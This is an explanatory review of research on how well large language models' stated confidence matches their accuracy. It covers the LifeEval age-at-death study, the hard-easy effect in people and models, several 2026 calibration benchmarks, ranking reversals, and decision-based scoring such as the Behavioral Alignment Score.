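Claude Sonnet 3.7 is almost perfectly calibrated on average, with a gap of −1.4 points. But its ECE is 0.040, and its slope of 0.180 shows that the gap is small partly because errors cancel. Since a regression line passes through the averages, and the average difficulty is 0.432, the line puts the model's confidence about 7 points too high on questions where the best guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, and about 9 points too low on questions where the best guess is certain to be right. GPT-o3 has an even smaller gap and nearly the same slope.

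Claude Haiku 3's large gap still understates the problem. Its slope of 0.996 means that its confidence was practically unrelated to difficulty. The same calculation puts its confidence about 73 points too high at a difficulty of 0.9 and 16 points too low on the easiest questions. Its ECE of 0.267 does not show this because the errors on easy and hard questions cancel within each bin, as they did in the earlier example of pooled tasks.

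Poor guesses account for some of the overconfidence. The maximum achievable score averages 56.8 percent, and most models came within about four points of it. Llama 3.1 8B fell 8.4 points short, which accounts for most of its 11.5-point gap. Claude Haiku 3 fell only 3.8 points short, so nearly all of its gap comes from overstated confidence.

Michael and colleagues classify the first five models in the table as reasoning models and the other six as chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Confidence can correlate highly with true probability and still be miscalibrated if it rises too slowly, but the reasoning models' confidence mostly rose at nearly the right rate.

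The labels "chat" and "reasoning" may not describe how the models ran. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, four models scored 95 to 97 percent, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model. The two Claude Sonnets, which it counts as reasoning models, scored 42 and 45 percent, much closer to the other chat models. Perhaps the Sonnets answered without their extended reasoning and Flash with it. On LifeEval, the models divide more clearly by slope. Flash and the five reasoning models are all below 0.33, and the other five models are all above 0.60.

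### The other five question sets

Michael and colleagues report an average confidence of 88 percent and an accuracy of 79 percent across all six sets. These figures do not quite match their detailed results, which give 81 percent confidence and 72 percent accuracy when each set is weighted by its number of questions. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 9 points in both cases.

The table below averages their detailed results over the 11 models.

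| Question set | Task | Questions kept | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 86 of 230 | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25.5 |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers | 1,790 of 2,000 | 52.1 | 68.9 | +16.8 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 of 3,270 | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10.5 |
| LifeEval | Age at death | 751 of 808 | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7.2 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 995 of 1,000 | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5.2 |
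| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 of 206 | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12.4 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets, SciQ and SAT-EN, and most overconfident on the logic puzzles in LSAT-AR, which fits the hard-easy effect. But the sets also differ in format, so difficulty may not be the only cause. On BoolQ, a model gives one confidence in its chosen answer. On SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR, it gives a probability for every option, which may encourage it to assign some probability to the wrong ones. That could contribute to the underconfidence on SciQ and SAT-EN, though the models were still overconfident on LSAT-AR with the same format.

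The HaluEval prompt presents an answer as one the model gave earlier and requests only the probability that it is correct. About half of the answers are deliberately false, so accuracy is the same for every model. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 95.7 percent, so it accepted nearly every answer. GPT-o3's was 53.8 percent, close to the actual share of correct answers.

The average for the logic puzzles combines two different groups of models. The four that solved nearly all of the puzzles had an average gap of −2 points. The other seven got 29 to 45 percent right and had an average gap of +41 points. Several of these seven stated about the same confidence as the successful models. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 89.5 percent confidence with 38.4 percent accuracy, while GPT-o3 averaged 81.5 percent confidence with 96.5 percent accuracy.

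None of the 11 models has a consistent gap across the six sets. DeepSeek-R1 comes closest, with a spread of 7 points, but its gap ranges from +11 on BoolQ to −7 on SAT-EN. Claude Haiku 3 has the largest spread, 25 points. Only Llama 3.1 8B was overconfident on every set, by 2 points on SAT-EN to 55 on the logic puzzles. Subtracting its mean gap of 18 points from every confidence would make it clearly underconfident on reading comprehension and leave it 37 points overconfident on the puzzles.

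### Rounded confidence

People usually give probabilities in round numbers, and so do most of these models. On LifeEval, 91.4 percent of the chat models' stated confidences were multiples of 5 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for the reasoning models. Four models used only multiples of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro used them just 18 percent of the time, about what one would expect from whole percentages with no preference for round numbers.

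Rounding to the nearest 5 percent moves a confidence by at most 2.5 points, so it cannot explain gaps of 10 or 20 points. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded 98.8 percent of its confidences and still had an ECE of only 0.063. How often a model rounds depends on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely rounded on LifeEval but rounded every confidence on HaluEval.

Michael and colleagues could compare token probabilities with stated confidence in three models. Fewer than 1 percent of the token probabilities were multiples of 5 percent. They were generally higher than stated confidence and often slightly worse calibrated. The researchers warn that this comparison is flawed, because an answer that has just appeared in a model's reasoning will have a very high token probability. Kim and Kang's experiment, which placed different text before the same answer, suggests the same problem.

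### The hard-easy effect in people

Psychologists found this pattern in people long before anyone looked for it in language models. In the usual experiment, people choose between two answers, for example whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and state a confidence between 0.5 and 1. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75 percent right and underconfident on easier sets. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes how researchers came to regard this pattern as a principal finding of calibration research.

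Some psychologists attribute the effect to a bias in thinking, such as a tendency to search memory for evidence that supports an answer already chosen. In 1994 Erev, Wallsten and Budescu argued that random error can produce it without any bias. If confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, the questions with the lowest and highest accuracy will both tend to have confidence closer to the average, which produces a hard-easy effect.

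Random error can produce a hard-easy effect when the limits of the probability scale cut off some of the errors. Suppose someone knows the true probability of being right but reports it with an error of +0.2 or −0.2, equally often. At a true probability of 0.5, the reports are 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.5. At 0.05, the reports are 0.25 and 0, because a probability cannot be negative, and they average 0.125. At 0.95, the reports are 1 and 0.75, which average 0.875. The average report is therefore too high at 0.05 and too low at 0.95, although the original errors favor neither direction.

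Sampling error in measured accuracy has a similar effect, as the previous section explained. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derives an exact condition. Let d be the proportion correct on each test and f the average confidence. Overconfidence falls as d rises whenever

sd(f) · corr(d, f) < sd(d),

where sd is the standard deviation and corr the correlation. This is the condition β < 1 from the previous section in another form. It holds for anyone whose confidence is unrelated to the questions, such as a student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. Because of sampling error in d, it also holds for someone who is perfectly calibrated on every question. Merkle concludes that the effect is present in almost every realistic experiment and therefore can't distinguish good judges from bad ones or support one psychological theory over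 another.

Juslin and colleagues reviewed the experiments with two-option questions and found that the effect nearly disappeared after they corrected for the ends of the scale and for errors in measured accuracy. They saw very little support in these data for a bias in how people think.

### Does noise explain the effect in models?

Michael and colleagues adopt the noise explanation for language models. They add that noise doesn't explain all the overconfidence, because a model may also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing.

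LifeEval calculates accuracy as a probability from the life table, so accuracy contains no sampling error and a perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of 0. Merkle's objection applies to ordinary tests, but on LifeEval the slope separates the models, ranging from 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3.

Errors cut off at 0 and 100 percent could contribute, but they would have to be very large. If errors are equally large in both directions, as in the example above, they must be about 59 points to raise a true probability of 9.6 percent to an average report of 34.2 percent, and about 31 points to lower 92.0 percent to 80.5 percent. The results fit better with models keeping their confidence too close to a usual level.

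Keeping confidence near a usual level can be reasonable for someone who cannot tell how hard a question is. Suppose a forecaster cannot see the radius and gives every LifeEval question a confidence of 53.4 percent, the models' average accuracy. This forecaster is conditionally calibrated, and its average gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. But its confidence is about 44 points too high at the 1-year radius and about 39 points too low at the 20-year radius. A forecaster can therefore show a hard-easy effect and still be conditionally calibrated, but the effect always violates per-input calibration.

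The noise explanation seems weaker for LifeEval than for human trivia experiments, because every LifeEval question states the radius. Someone answering a trivia question has to guess how hard it is, while a model can infer from the radius that a range of three ages is much harder to get right than a range of 41. A tendency to stay near the average also doesn't explain why the models were overconfident by 7.2 points overall.

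### Earlier comparisons with people

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reported that Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. Michael and colleagues' later claim that their documentation of hard-easy effects in AI confidence is novel is therefore too strong. They cite the earlier paper, but only as evidence that neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

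Xu and colleagues modeled their experiment on Moore and Healy's study of human overconfidence. They used high-school, college and expert questions in physics, chemistry and biology, with ten questions in each prompt. The models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. When a standard prompt asked for an answer and a confidence level, GPT-4o's ECE was 2.9 points on high-school biology, where it got 94.8 percent right, and 48.5 points on expert chemistry, where it got 35.0 percent right.

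They also asked the models to estimate how many of the ten questions they could answer, without answering them. With this request, GPT-4o's ECE averaged 13.2 points over the nine combinations of subject and level, compared with 23.2 for the ordinary request. (The summary column in the paper seems to have swapped GPT-4o's averages with Claude's.) On SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 87 percent to 25 percent. Its accuracy in the second condition was 36 percent, so it went from severe overconfidence to moderate underconfidence.

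Other researchers had also compared models with people. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, an earlier workshop paper, used psychological theories of human overconfidence to examine overconfidence in models. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people recruited online answered some of the same questions as the models. These participants got 66 percent right and were far less overconfident than any model of similar accuracy. For nearly 35 percent of their answers, they put their chance of being right at 50 percent.

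Michael and colleagues add a better measure of difficulty. Xu and colleagues had to rely on education levels and on the models' own accuracy, and the models sometimes did better on college questions than on high-school ones. LifeEval varies difficulty on a continuous scale that does not depend on the model being tested.

### Models that know the life tables

The life tables are public, so they were probably in some models' training data. Michael and colleagues searched the written reasoning in all 8,261 LifeEval responses for signs of this, then used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the strength of the evidence. Its ratings were strong for 22.3 percent of the responses, weak for 26.9 percent and none for 50.7 percent.

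The strong evidence was concentrated in a few models, including most of the best calibrated ones. The table lists the six models with the lowest slopes.

| Model | Responses with strong evidence | Responses with no evidence | Slope, all responses | Slope, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 45 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0% | 35 | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.1% | 692 | 0.180 | 0.177 |
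| GPT-o3 | 50.1% | 36 | 0.189 | 0.412 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 261 | 0.192 | 0.238 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.3% | 483 | 0.327 | 0.264 |

The hard-easy effect remains in responses that show no evidence of exposure to the life tables. The five models not in this table had slopes between 0.60 and 0.99 on those responses, so exposure did not create the effect. The advantage of the reasoning models is less certain, because DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3 each have at most 45 such responses, and only three questions show no evidence of exposure in any of the five reasoning models. The best remaining support for the advantage comes from the two Claude Sonnets, whose slopes stayed low over hundreds of responses.

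The check has its own weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and a model can use what it remembers of the tables without mentioning them. The responses without evidence also come from harder questions for some models than for others. GPT-o3's accuracy on these responses was 42.1 percent and Llama 3.1 70B's was 66.3 percent, so their slopes come from different mixtures of questions.

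A response is still valid if the model knows the tables, because a well-informed forecaster would know them too and the model still has to state the right probability. But a model that recalls the death rates and adds them up is doing arithmetic, whereas in a trivia question it mainly has to estimate how far to trust its own memory. Good calibration on LifeEval may therefore be weak evidence of good calibration on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of +2.8 points on LifeEval but +11.1 on BoolQ.

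### Missing questions

Michael and colleagues kept only the questions for which all 11 models had given a usable answer. They dropped responses that were incomplete or badly formatted, responses that gave every option a probability of zero, and 54 responses in which a model hedged with a phrase such as "maybe". Dropping the hedged responses removed some cases in which a model expressed doubt, though only a small number for a study of this size.

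The loss is serious only for the logic puzzles, where 144 of the 230 questions were lost. If models were more likely to give incomplete answers to the hardest puzzles, the remaining 86 are easier than the original set. With 86 questions and an accuracy near 40 percent, the 95 percent interval for a single model's gap is also about 10 points on either side. Sampling error can't explain the gaps of 26 to 55 points among the seven weaker models, but it could explain small differences between those models.

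### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in the study, and no one appears to have published a replication of LifeEval with models from 2026. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It compares stated confidence with accuracy for 12 models on a standard group of tasks and a hard group. The gap, confidence minus accuracy, was 12 to 40 points larger on the hard tasks for every model. GPT's gap rose from +10.8 to +37.2 points and Claude's from −2.5 to +19.6. Only Claude had a negative gap on the standard tasks, so these results are much stronger evidence of overconfidence on hard tasks than of underconfidence on easier ones.

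In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. They could identify the hardest problems, but on the rest their ratings were only weakly related to how often they succeeded. A model that cannot tell which problems are hard for it has little basis for adjusting its confidence, although a difficulty rating is not itself a statement of confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, finds that more reasoning effort generally improves calibration but that newer models are not always better calibrated than older ones.

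## Benchmark comparisons across models and tasks

LifeEval varies difficulty precisely, but it covers only one subject. To compare models on several kinds of questions, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They kept the questions private so that the answers could not end up in training data. There are 50 questions in each of four categories:

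- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- High-precision mathematics, where one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable questions, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each model answered the full set of questions three times, giving a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. The table ranks the results by Brier score. The last column gives the skill score, which compares each model's Brier score with the one it would get if its confidence were always equal to its own accuracy.

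| Model | Brier score | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | 70.5 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8 | 0.076 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1 | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5 | 0.083 | 0.36 |
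| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9 | 0.078 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0 | 0.096 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5 | 0.141 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8 | 0.110 | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3 | 0.124 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4 | 0.198 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6 | 0.188 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8 | 0.169 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3 | 0.344 | −0.48 |

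Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. Opus leads in Brier score only before rounding, and the two models' scores varied from run to run with standard deviations of 0.006 (Opus) and 0.012 (Gemini). They differ more clearly on a version of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins, with 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini, but GPT-5 Standard is slightly ahead of both on ordinary ECE. Gemini ranks only seventh of the 15 models by skill score, because its low Brier score is due in large part to its high accuracy.

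Accuracy also distorts the comparison with random guessing. Guessing at random with a constant confidence of 25 percent gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. But a model that always gave its own accuracy as its confidence would also do worse than 0.1875 if that accuracy were between 25 and 75 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, but its skill score is positive, which means its confidence scored better than a constant 67.3 percent, its accuracy, would have.

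The human baseline is a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer correctly answered 92 percent of the spatial questions, 88 percent of the mathematics questions, 56 percent of the word lookups and 28 percent of the unknowable questions. The categories are equally large, so the overall figure should be 66 percent, but the paper reports 70.5 percent. One person's results can't show how people would do in general, and the difference of 0.002 between the volunteer and the two best models is far too small to rank them.

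The treatment of refusals also affects the ranking. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace each refusal with a random answer at 25 percent confidence, because leaving them out would favor models that refuse hard questions. But these replacement answers are calibrated by construction. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7 percent of the time, more than any other model, so its high skill score may partly reflect this rule. Most refusals of word-lookup questions were about copyright and had little to do with uncertainty.

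On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25 percent confidence but were right far more often than that. Perhaps some of the correct options were more typical than the alternatives, which would let a model guess better than its stated confidence implied. The prompt may also have contributed, since it defined 25 as guessing randomly among the four options.

The paper charts the calibration gap for each category but does not give the exact values. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories, and its ECE of 0.069 means its gap over the whole set was at most about 7 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions and slightly underconfident on unknowable ones, so no single constant could correct both errors.

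### How accuracy affects the rankings

The problem with comparing Gemini and Opus by Brier score is a general one. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence q and gets a share a of them right. As Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, point out, its scores are then

- ECE = |a − q|
- Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q).

If two models always give a confidence of 0.9, but the first has an accuracy of 0.6 and the second 0.8, the first has an ECE of 0.3 and a Brier score of 0.33, while the second has an ECE of 0.1 and a Brier score of 0.17. The second model looks much better calibrated, although both report the same confidence on every input.

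The same thing happens when confidence varies. Let r be a model's average confidence on its right answers and w its average confidence on its wrong ones. Then

average confidence = a·r + (1 − a)·w = w + (r − w)·a

gap = w − (1 − r + w)·a.

With r = 0.9 and w = 0.6, raising accuracy by 0.2 lowers the gap by 0.14. Yang, Zhang and colleagues prove that ECE falls by the same amount if the model is overconfident in every bin.

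This formula is the straight line from the earlier section, with α = w and β = r − w. The values 0.9 and 0.6 give that section's example, α = 0.6 and β = 0.3. If r and w stay the same from task to task while accuracy changes, the gap can be constant only when r − w = 1, which requires a confidence of 1 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one. Any other model can keep a constant gap only if it becomes less confident on harder tasks, in its right answers, its wrong answers or both.

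Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared eight pairs of open models or settings on five question sets. Three pairs were a small and a large model from the same family, and five were the same model with more and less reasoning. Across the 40 combinations of pair and question set, the differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95 percent interval −0.81 to −0.45), so the more accurate member of a pair tended to have the lower ECE.

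They then repeated each comparison in three ways that control for accuracy:

- Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The median share of questions kept was 78 percent.
- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps all the answers but reweights one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matches the other's. To bring a model from an accuracy of 0.8 down to 0.5, each right answer counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each wrong one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times.
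- Candidate-aligned comparison pools the answers from both models and has each model rate the whole pool. This also reveals whether a model favors its own answers.

The choice of method can change the outcome, as it does for two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA. The 7-billion-parameter model got 41.4 percent of the questions right and the 72-billion-parameter model 71.7 percent. The table gives the ECE of their stated confidence in percentage points.

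| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 32.8 | 20.6 |
| Instance-aligned | 27.0 | 27.6 |
| Distribution-aligned | 32.8 | 40.0 |
| Candidate-aligned | 28.4 | 18.6 |

The larger model does clearly better than the smaller one in the uncorrected comparison. It does worse when the right and wrong answers have the same weight for both models, but better again when both models rate the same answers.

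In the full experiment, the ranking reversed in 265 of 720 comparisons, or 37 percent. The comparisons covered 40 combinations, three ways of reading confidence, two scores and three controls. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, 122 of the reversals (17 percent of all comparisons) held up in at least 95 percent of the resamples. Reversals were much more common when the two accuracies differed by more than 0.1.

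A reversal does not prove that the original ranking was wrong, though. Suppose model A gets every question right with probability 0.8 and always gives a confidence of 0.8, while model B does the same with 0.5. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting A's answers to match B's accuracy of 0.5 leaves A's confidence at 0.8, so A's ECE rises from 0 to 0.3 while B's stays at 0. Now suppose that in a sample of 100 questions, A gets 80 right and B gets 50 right, all of them among A's 80. The instance-aligned comparison keeps the 50 questions both models got right and the 20 both got wrong, so accuracy is 0.71. A's ECE is then 0.09 and B's is 0.21. The two controls rank these equally calibrated models in opposite orders.

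Both controls choose or weight answers by whether they were correct, which Dawid ruled out for weather forecasts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues state that reweighting assumes confidence on right answers and on wrong answers stays comparable when accuracy changes. This assumption fails if a model appropriately lowers its confidence on harder questions.

The candidate-aligned comparison avoids this problem because both models rate the same answers. It seems the safest of the three for ranking models, although Yang, Zhang and colleagues recommend the distribution-aligned one as the default. But the candidate-aligned comparison measures how well a model judges a pool that includes another model's answers, while most users care about a model's confidence in its own answers. For them the uncorrected ECE is still the relevant number, though a low value doesn't prove better self-knowledge.

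### Confidence by subject

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used for decades to study perception, offers another way to separate accuracy from the quality of confidence. In a typical experiment, a person has to decide whether a faint tone was present. The measure d′ describes how well the person distinguishes the two cases:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

Here Z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Someone who reports a tone in 84 percent of the trials that have one and 16 percent of the trials that don't has a d′ of about 2.

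If the person also rates their confidence in each decision, researchers can calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), an M-ratio below 1 means confidence is less informative than the evidence behind the decisions would allow.

Cacioli applied these measures to language models in the first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* in March 2026. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 answers. Confidence was measured by the average log-probability of the tokens. Mistral had the highest d′ (1.597) but the lowest M-ratio (0.852). The subject with the lowest M-ratio was science and technology for Llama-3-Instruct and Gemma-2, arts and literature for Mistral, and history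 and politics for Llama-3-Base. The evidence for differences between subjects was weak, because only one model showed a statistically significant difference and the preregistered test required two.

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, later withdrew the M-ratio results. The M-ratio requires a choice between two alternatives, which open-ended questions don't offer. The original analysis also calculated d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1 whatever the model does.

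In July, a third version of the paper corrected a grading error. The automatic grader had often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, missing 53 percent of one model's correct answers but only 26 percent of another's. Fixing this raised Mistral's accuracy from 42.7 to 56.0 percent. Errors this large would also change any calibration gap, since each rejected correct answer makes the model look more overconfident.

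In place of the M-ratio, Cacioli now uses the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

normalized information = I(z; c)/H(z)

The numerator is the mutual information between correctness and confidence, and the denominator is the entropy of correctness. The ratio is 0 if confidence is unrelated to correctness, and it approaches 1 as confidence comes closer to fully separating right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the corrected results by subject on TriviaQA, in percent, starting with the subject that has the lowest average.

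| Subject | Llama-3-Instruct | Mistral | Llama-3-Base | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 14.0 | 14.8 | 25.6 | 7.9 |
| Geography | 24.1 | 18.4 | 28.4 | 8.4 |
| History and politics | 24.4 | 19.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 |
| Sports | 35.0 | 21.3 | 26.9 | 12.7 |
| Arts and literature | 31.4 | 21.3 | 32.4 | 19.1 |
| Pop culture | 34.5 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 27.5 |

Science and technology is now the weakest subject for all four models, though for Gemma-2 it is barely weaker than geography. The earlier finding that the weakest subject differs by model therefore no longer holds. Cacioli also warns that the grader still makes mistakes. In a check of answers it had rejected, 18.4 percent were correct.

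Confidence can be much more informative in one subject than in another. Gemma-2's confidence removed 27.5 percent of the uncertainty on pop culture but only 7.9 percent on science and technology. Comparing calibration gaps would not reveal this difference in discrimination.

Cacioli links this measure to a practical benefit. If a user keeps only the more confident half of the answers, Llama-3-Base's accuracy rises from 47.8 to 74.0 percent and Gemma-2's from 62.7 to 80.1 percent. The gains rank the four models in the same order as normalized information does, but with only four models this is modest evidence of a link. Gemma-2 also had less room to improve. Confidence that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have added 47.8 percentage points for Llama-3-Base and 37.3 for Gemma-2, so the two models achieved 55 and 47 percent of the possible gain.

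### Scoring the decision to accept an answer

ECE and the Brier score do not penalize a wrong answer at 99 percent confidence much more than one at 90 percent, but the difference can be large for someone who acts on the answers. The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) takes this into account. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) derives it from a user who accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least a threshold t. Accepting a right answer gains 1, accepting a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and rejecting an answer gains nothing. The user in the earlier example, who gained 1 or lost 4, had a threshold of 0.8.

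Different users have different thresholds, so BAS averages the result over all values of t from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence c is accepted by every user whose threshold is at most c. A right answer therefore scores c. A wrong one scores

−∫ t/(1 − t) dt = c + ln(1 − c), with the integral running from 0 to c.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score at stated confidence c is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), which is maximized at c = p. BAS is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it penalizes confident errors very differently.

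| Confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | BAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | −3.62 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | −5.91 |

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on medical exam questions (MedQA), problems from a mathematics competition (AIME), and short factual questions (SimpleQA, published by Wei and colleagues in 2024). They used SimpleQA to see whether models hold back when they don't know the answer. Every model had a negative BAS on SimpleQA, which means that users would have done better on average by rejecting all of its answers.

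Models with nearly the same ECE can have very different BAS. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had ECEs of 68.1 and 68.8 percent but BAS of −2.97 and −1.26. On AIME, their ECEs were 52.8 and 54.8 percent and their BAS −3.81 and −1.42. Llama 3.3 had more wrong answers with confidence close to 1. Raising the confidence of one wrong answer from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.09 to its calibration error but lowers its BAS by 2.2.

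The drawback of this sensitivity is that one near-certain mistake can dominate the whole score, as *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) notes in using BAS to evaluate models on multi-step tasks. A wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 would make BAS infinitely negative, so evaluators must cap confidence just below 1 to keep the score finite. For models that often state 100 percent confidence, the choice of cap can affect the score as much as the models' behavior does.

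In practice, BAS also ranks models much as log loss does. Log loss is an older proper scoring rule that, at confidence c, gives a penalty of −ln(1 − c) for a wrong answer and −ln c for a right one. The two differ mainly in how they treat underconfidence. A right answer with a confidence of 0.01 has a log loss of 4.6, but in BAS it scores 0.01 instead of 1. Wu and colleagues found that the two were highly correlated because the models were rarely underconfident. Unlike log loss, BAS can be interpreted directly in terms of accepting and rejecting answers.

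The prompt affected BAS more than the choice between Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium did. When Wu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 list three possible answers with a probability for each and used the most probable one, its BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Its lower score with the ordinary prompt was therefore partly due to how the researchers asked for confidence.

### Are the gaps consistent across tasks?

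Few benchmark papers publish the signed gap for each task, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues publish accuracy and ECE for each question set, which is enough for a rough check. The next table gives both for stated confidence, in percentage points. FreshQA and TriviaQA contain factual questions, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it answers, and GPT-OSS has low and high settings for the amount of reasoning.

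| Model | FreshQA: accuracy / ECE | TriviaQA: accuracy / ECE | GPQA: accuracy / ECE | Range of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 / 53.3 | 41.4 / 32.8 | 33.3 / 54.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 / 42.3 | 71.7 / 20.6 | 50.0 / 41.2 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.1 / 50.7 | 59.9 / 29.9 | 18.7 / 63.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.3 / 32.9 | 79.1 / 18.9 | 39.9 / 45.5 | 26.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 26.8 / 60.7 | 45.3 / 45.2 | 46.0 / 42.5 | 18.2 |
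| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 36.1 / 46.4 | 60.3 / 33.8 | 61.6 / 25.9 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 31.3 / 37.6 | 54.1 / 25.1 | 51.5 / 39.2 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 41.6 / 52.8 | 64.5 / 28.9 | 67.7 / 31.9 | 23.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 35.8 / 42.0 | 52.0 / 22.2 | 56.6 / 19.7 | 22.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 40.1 / 47.8 | 60.3 / 25.0 | 74.2 / 9.2 | 38.6 |

ECE equals the gap only if a model is overconfident at every confidence level. This is probably close to true for most of these results, because the errors are large and the models gave high confidence to many of their wrong answers. If so, none of the ten has a consistent gap across tasks. Even for the steadiest, Qwen3-32B without thinking, the gap varies by 14 points across three tasks. Sampling error is too small to explain such differences, even on GPQA, which has only 198 questions.

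A model's average confidence is at most the sum of its accuracy and ECE, and equals that sum when the model is overconfident throughout. For GPT-OSS-20B at the high setting, the sums are 87.9, 85.3 and 83.4, so its average confidence apparently stayed almost the same or fell slightly while its accuracy rose from 40 to 74 percent. For Qwen3-8B without thinking, the sums are 87.5, 90.5 and 88.5. These models are close to the case β = 0, in which average confidence indicates almost nothing about how well the model does on a task. In other models, confidence rises more with accuracy. For Qwen2.5-72B, the sum rises from 81.0 on FreshQA to 92.3 on TriviaQA, though this is still only about a third of the rise in accuracy.

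The results from Wu and colleagues fit this pattern. Large models had an ECE near zero on MedQA, so their gaps there were also near zero. On SimpleQA, the ECEs of the 12 models ranged from 49.0 to 84.2 percent. A developer who tested only on medical exam questions would not have seen this miscalibration. MedQA lists answer options and SimpleQA does not, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the difference.

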